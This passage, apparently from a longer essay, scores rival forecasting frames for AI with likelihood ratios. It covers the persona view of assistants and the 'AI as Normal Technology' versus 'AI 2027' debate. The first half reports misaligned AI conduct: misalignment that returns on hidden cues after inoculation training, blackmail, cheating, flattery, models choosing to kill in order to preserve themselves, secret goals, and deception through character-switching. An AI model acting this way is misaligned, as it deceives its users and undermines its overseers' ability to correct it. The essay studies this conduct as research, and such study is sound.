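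The clearest problem for the view of AI assistants as human-like characters comes from attempts to remove misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting often removes misalignment on standard tests, but some still appears when prompts contain cues that resemble the training data. Mixing good examples into the data, or adding them afterwards, had the same limitation. Some models gave no misaligned answers until a seemingly harmless cue appeared in the prompt. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), even instructions opposite in meaning to the one used in training can bring the behaviour back.

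If a requested flaw were no evidence of malice, there should be little malice left to bring back, and an opposite instruction should make it even less likely. Supporters can reply that the model learned two characters and that the cue determines which one appears. This may be true, but they added it after the result. In 2025, a referee of the original paper had suggested instead that the model might not have perceived deception, and that the words about a security class might have acted as a strong cue for normal behaviour. That account better fits both the later results and the finding that an instruction revives the behaviour more strongly when it puts the network in an internal state closer to its state during training.

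The referee had not made a forecast either, and Tan and colleagues had already reported in October 2025 that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring back the misalignment. But the episode shows a weakness in the persona view. It helps predict which character training favours, but is much less useful for predicting when that character will appear.

Marks and colleagues make one forecast that would be easy to score. Developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say either that it does not know them or that it cannot share them. The first answer is a lie, so the persona view predicts that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on each answer, and compare how often they lie on a fixed list of unrelated questions. A theory that the model learns only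 the trained answer would predict no difference between the copies.

### Alien drives or human failings

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from "unpredictable alien drives". Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, read six kinds of AI misconduct as signs of alien drives: the blackmail, cheating and flattery already mentioned, models choosing to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion or suicide. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

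The two sides cite different features of the same incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the models' misbehavior, which is evidence against the idea that AI is easy to make nice. But a theory of human drives also predicts some misconduct, because people blackmail and cheat. Barnett and colleagues cite the human form of the misconduct, but a system with alien goals that had learned to act by imitating human text would probably also misbehave in human ways.

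If an incident of this kind has a probability of 0.8 under the alien view and 0.85 under the human view, the likelihood ratio is 0.94. Even six independent incidents would lower it only to about 0.7, and these six are not independent, since Yudkowsky and Soares chose them after the fact and several involve similar models. A reader who began undecided should therefore remain nearly undecided.

Another example gives the persona view a little more support. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk. Training is very unlikely to have given Claude a real desire to make paperclips, but a model playing an AI with a secret goal might well choose this familiar one. However, the researchers'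 opening strongly suggested a villain, so the example provides little evidence of what Claude would do unprompted.

Emergent misalignment has become part of this dispute. In an online discussion, one participant called it the sort of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. They had always expected training to generalise in crazy ways, so that developers would not get what they wanted. Another replied that the misaligned models were more like cartoon villains, and were not alien or inscrutable.

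Both have a point, but a frame that predicts surprises has to spread its probability over many possible surprises. The first participant's examples were a model that tampers with its reward, one with an incomprehensible moral principle, and one obsessed with predicting text. Suppose someone holding this older view assigned a probability of 0.95 to some strange result, divided evenly among ten kinds, so that a cartoon villain got 0.095. A persona theorist who had given the villain 0.3 beforehand would have won by a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1, but no one is known to have done so. The older view gave a useful warning that something would go wrong, but it did not predict what that would be.

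### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, which they call the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters. At the other end, the network is a shoggoth, named after a fictional monster, which plays the Assistant for alien reasons of its own and could one day stop pretending.

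An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, and a perfect understanding of both characters would not reveal the deception.

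Some evidence suggests that training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that ended just before the result of a coin flip. The next task would be a probability puzzle if the coin landed heads, or planning to poison a city's water if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pre-trained version typically gave the two about equal chances. A pure simulator of ordinary text should not favor either task. Marks and colleagues note that a shoggoth with preferences would explain the result, but so would the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters.

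They explain other behaviour that isn't human-like as poor acting. Models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. On this account, the network is trying to portray a sensible character but lacks the ability. That is plausible, but the account becomes hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and strange behaviour is treated as only a bug. The explanation can still be tested, because it implies that such errors should become rarer as models become more capable. If capable models go on behaving strangely in ways that serve some purpose, the explanation fails.

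The analogy to a human-like character may also become less reliable as post-training grows. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch pursue their goals without drawing on any human character. Marks and colleagues did not notice their model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could. They suggest the Assistant might become less like a person if its training involved, for example, industrial sensors or direct control of many factories at once.

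This suggests a question on which the alien and human views differ. Researchers would prepare several dozen narrow training sets, some based on things people do and others on tasks like running a factory from raw sensor readings. They would train models on each set for different lengths of time. Beforehand, one group of forecasters would read each training set, describe the sort of character that would behave that way, and give probabilities for how the model will act in unrelated situations, such as whether it will hide a mistake or ask for more access than it needs. A second group would forecast from the same material without being told to think about character.

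The test is whether the first group has the lower Brier score on the models with the longest and least human-like training. Supporters of the human view might give this a probability of 0.8, and supporters of the alien view 0.3. If it happens, the result favors the human view by 2.7 to 1, and if not, it favors the alien view by 3.5 to 1. Both probabilities are invented, and each side should supply its own before the training starts. Researchers should also publish the scores for shorter training, because an advantage that shrinks as training lengthens would be a warning sign for the human view even if the first group still came out ahead.

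## Electricity: forecasts of slow adoption made in 2025

In April 2025, two groups published opposing views of AI's future within two weeks of each other. Both made forecasts for the next few years, so readers don't have to infer their expectations from old essays.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Narayanan often uses the example of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Early attempts to electrify factories brought little advantage, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Owners often just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Productivity rose much more once each machine had its own motor, because owners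 could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required new buildings, training and management, and took decades.

By analogy with electricity, companies will gain little from AI until they reorganise around it, and that will be slow because habits, contracts and laws change slowly. The forecast also depends on AI not doing much of the reorganising itself, an assumption that does not come from the analogy. An AI as capable as the best engineers and managers could perhaps redesign a factory, which an electric motor could not do.

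### Ability, adoption and economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan proposes measuring methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help people, early use with surveys, and the final stage, when organisations adapt, with economic statistics.

The electricity comparison includes no forecast that AI's abilities will stall. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that effects would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They do expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at two tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They base this on the idea that people already do these tasks nearly as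 well as possible, so whether they are right would not count for or against the analogy.

On adoption, Narayanan's talk contrasts the 40 per cent of American adults who were using generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in which people used it. It estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI:

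gain in productivity = share of hours × gain per hour = 0.035 × 0.25 = 0.00875

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating deployment as adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades. Asked what 2027 would be like, they said it would be much like 2025. They gave no probabilities but said this was their median outcome. They also call their central thesis a "very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. If so, the thesis turning out to be true would be little evidence for the comparison with electricity. The forecasts about 2027 and about decades of delay are more useful for a score because they could more easily be wrong.

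### The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. AI takes over all the company's coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario is a causal story based largely on trends, not an analogy, but it can still serve as the rival to the electricity frame.

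In February 2026 the scenario's authors graded its forecasts for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). These are some of the results:

| Forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
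| AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June | OpenAI did in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| AI personal assistants struggle to gain widespread use | Correct |
| AI does nothing as extreme, unprompted, as in 2023–24 | Disputed, because of Grok's "MechaHitler" episode |

The close race is what Hanson's economic reasoning would have suggested.

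The scenario also forecasts that by the end of 2026 the leading company will have annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and that AI will make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. A model behind the scenario implies that AI will by then complete, with 80 per cent reliability, coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the measurable forecasts were coming true at about 65 per cent of the expected pace. In the scenario, the rapid takeoff began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. Dividing these waiting times by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

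The choice of average matters here too. Averaging the 15 forecasts individually gives a pace of 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so it is reasonable that the paper averages by category instead. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the story is right and only its speed is in doubt. However slow progress turns out to be, the calculation delays the takeoff but never makes it less likely.

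Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for the same year, which provides a baseline for the scenario. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The scenario's optimism about SWE-bench was therefore common at the time, but its revenue forecast was unusually accurate.

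The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything was 2028, while Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author, both had medians of 2031. Progress at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace is slower than the published forecast, but it is roughly what Lifland and Larsen should have expected.

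### What the two groups agreed on

In July 2025, members of both groups met at a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, "strong AGI" means AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

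Both groups expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would be a normal technology until then. They expected industries to hand over tasks to AI gradually, with people still doing most jobs at the start of 2029. They expected research to speed up only moderately, because automating one part leaves another part as the bottleneck. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they would not be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight in 2029.

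The article names only one observation that would clearly decide between them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and companies deploy it within the next decade. They wrote elsewhere that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better ones. The two groups promised to develop earlier tests but did not list any in the article.

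By then, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had moved their medians for strong AGI to 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. They later shortened their timelines again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next update shortened the timelines slightly more.

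### The score to December 2026

AI's abilities have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

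This result is harder to dismiss than most benchmark scores because the freelance projects come from actual clients. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that easily measured tasks seldom resemble the complex work of a profession, but that gap is smaller here. The index still measures ability, not how many clients have stopped hiring people.

More than a billion people now use AI, but this figure includes people who use it for a minute a week, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor warned about. Counts of personal assistant users have the same weakness. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's assistant within a month and a half. The share of working hours spent using AI would be a much better measure. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September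 2026), Lambert thought AI was still a "rounding error" in everyday life, though that is one observer's impression.

Employment has changed little so far. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0 per cent, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. Both groups expected most people to keep their jobs at this stage, so low unemployment does not favour the electricity frame over its rival.

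AI's part in AI research is the most relevant evidence, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI's estimate that agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours measures how often they succeed, not how much faster research has become. The AI Futures Project cites a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed. Even a true doubling would speed up research as a whole by less:

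overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of research time spent on coding, and s is how many times faster coding becomes. If coding takes half the time and becomes twice as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.33. To reach the scenario's 1.9 through the same doubling of coding speed alone, coding would need to take up about 95 per cent of research time. AI also helps with other parts of research, but experiments still have to wait for computing power.

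One shared forecast has already failed, at least for mathematics. The joint article predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Both groups underestimated AI, so the failure does not favour either.

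The next table turns this evidence into a rough score. The probabilities are invented, but they try to respect what each group wrote.

| Result by December 2026 | Electricity | AI 2027 | Ratio, AI 2027 to electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at 40% or more of the freelance projects | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| US unemployment is below 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Experts reject research papers written by agents | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
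| AI proves a famous conjecture | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The third row refers to an evaluation by Kapoor's group, described below. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent has no row because it probably reflects the same progress as the freelance result. Together the ratios favour AI 2027 by about 1.5 to 1, which would move a reader from even odds to 60 per cent. That shift depends almost entirely on the first row. A reader who thinks the electricity frame allowed for the freelance result as easily as AI 2027 did would slightly favour the electricity frame.

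A better test would begin when an AI company reaches the automated coder milestone. Lifland's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence is about two years, and Kokotajlo's is about one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to keep progress much slower. Suppose they assigned a probability of 0.02 to superintelligence within two years of the milestone, while Lifland's median implies 0.5. If superintelligence arrived in that time, the result would favour Lifland by 25 to 1, and if it didn't, the result would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by about 2 to 1.

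### The position of November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. They criticise those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, including many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

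Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They ask whether trials could become faster, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. This is a sensible suggestion, but it makes the forecast harder to score. If regulators adopted it and new drugs arrived quickly, supporters of the forecast could credit the reforms, even though the forecast was of slow change.

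Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improvement has also shifted. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, though they admitted in a footnote that this would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) described the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. The newer version is more cautious, but it forecasts less because it no longer covers the case that matters most in *AI 2027*.

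Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test for self-improvement regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. If that gap persists as models improve, it will be good evidence for their view. A single early round is weaker evidence, because AI 2027 did not predict that agents would be able to do all of AI research by 2026 either.

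### Does "this technology is different" have a poor record?

The electricity comparison appeals partly because people have often wrongly expected a new technology to transform work quickly. In his talk, Narayanan recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, yet radiology is projected to grow for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts for 2026. They consider his forecasts of AI technology "eerily accurate" but his forecasts of its social effects mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

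These are fair warnings, but two memorable examples are not a base rate. To calculate one, someone would have to list past claims of rapid change, including those that came true, and the result would depend on the list. Suppose it contains ten technologies that people expected to transform the economy within ten years, and none did. Laplace's formula gives the next one a probability of 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If the list contains only inventions that sped up research itself, and one of two such cases brought rapid change, the probability is 2/4, or 50 per cent. (These counts are invented.)

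The delays may also be getting shorter. An IMF article (2025) notes that the productivity gains from computing and communications were unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. Someone who extrapolated that trend would expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, even without believing anything in AI 2027.

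Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. If such an invention adds 10 per cent to output per hour over 20 years, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for those 20 years and then returns to its old rate. A dynamo has longer-lasting effects because it leads to many further inventions, and a microscope makes research more productive. All three are normal technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, yet they lead to quite different forecasts. AI 2027 in effect extends the microscope analogy by describing AI that helps to build better AI.

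One critique of the electricity frame, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Another, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six claims, the first of which is that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. The historian Adam Tooze is suspicious of the frame for a different reason. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he observes that people who look to history in uncertain times tend to choose stories with reassuring endings.

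That motive doesn't make a comparison false, and people who expect upheaval can choose their examples just as selectively. The slow adoption of earlier technologies is a good starting point for forecasting the use of AI in hospitals, courts and factories, because many of the same obstacles remain. It is a much weaker guide to the speed of AI research, because AI, unlike the electric motor, can be used to help design its successors.
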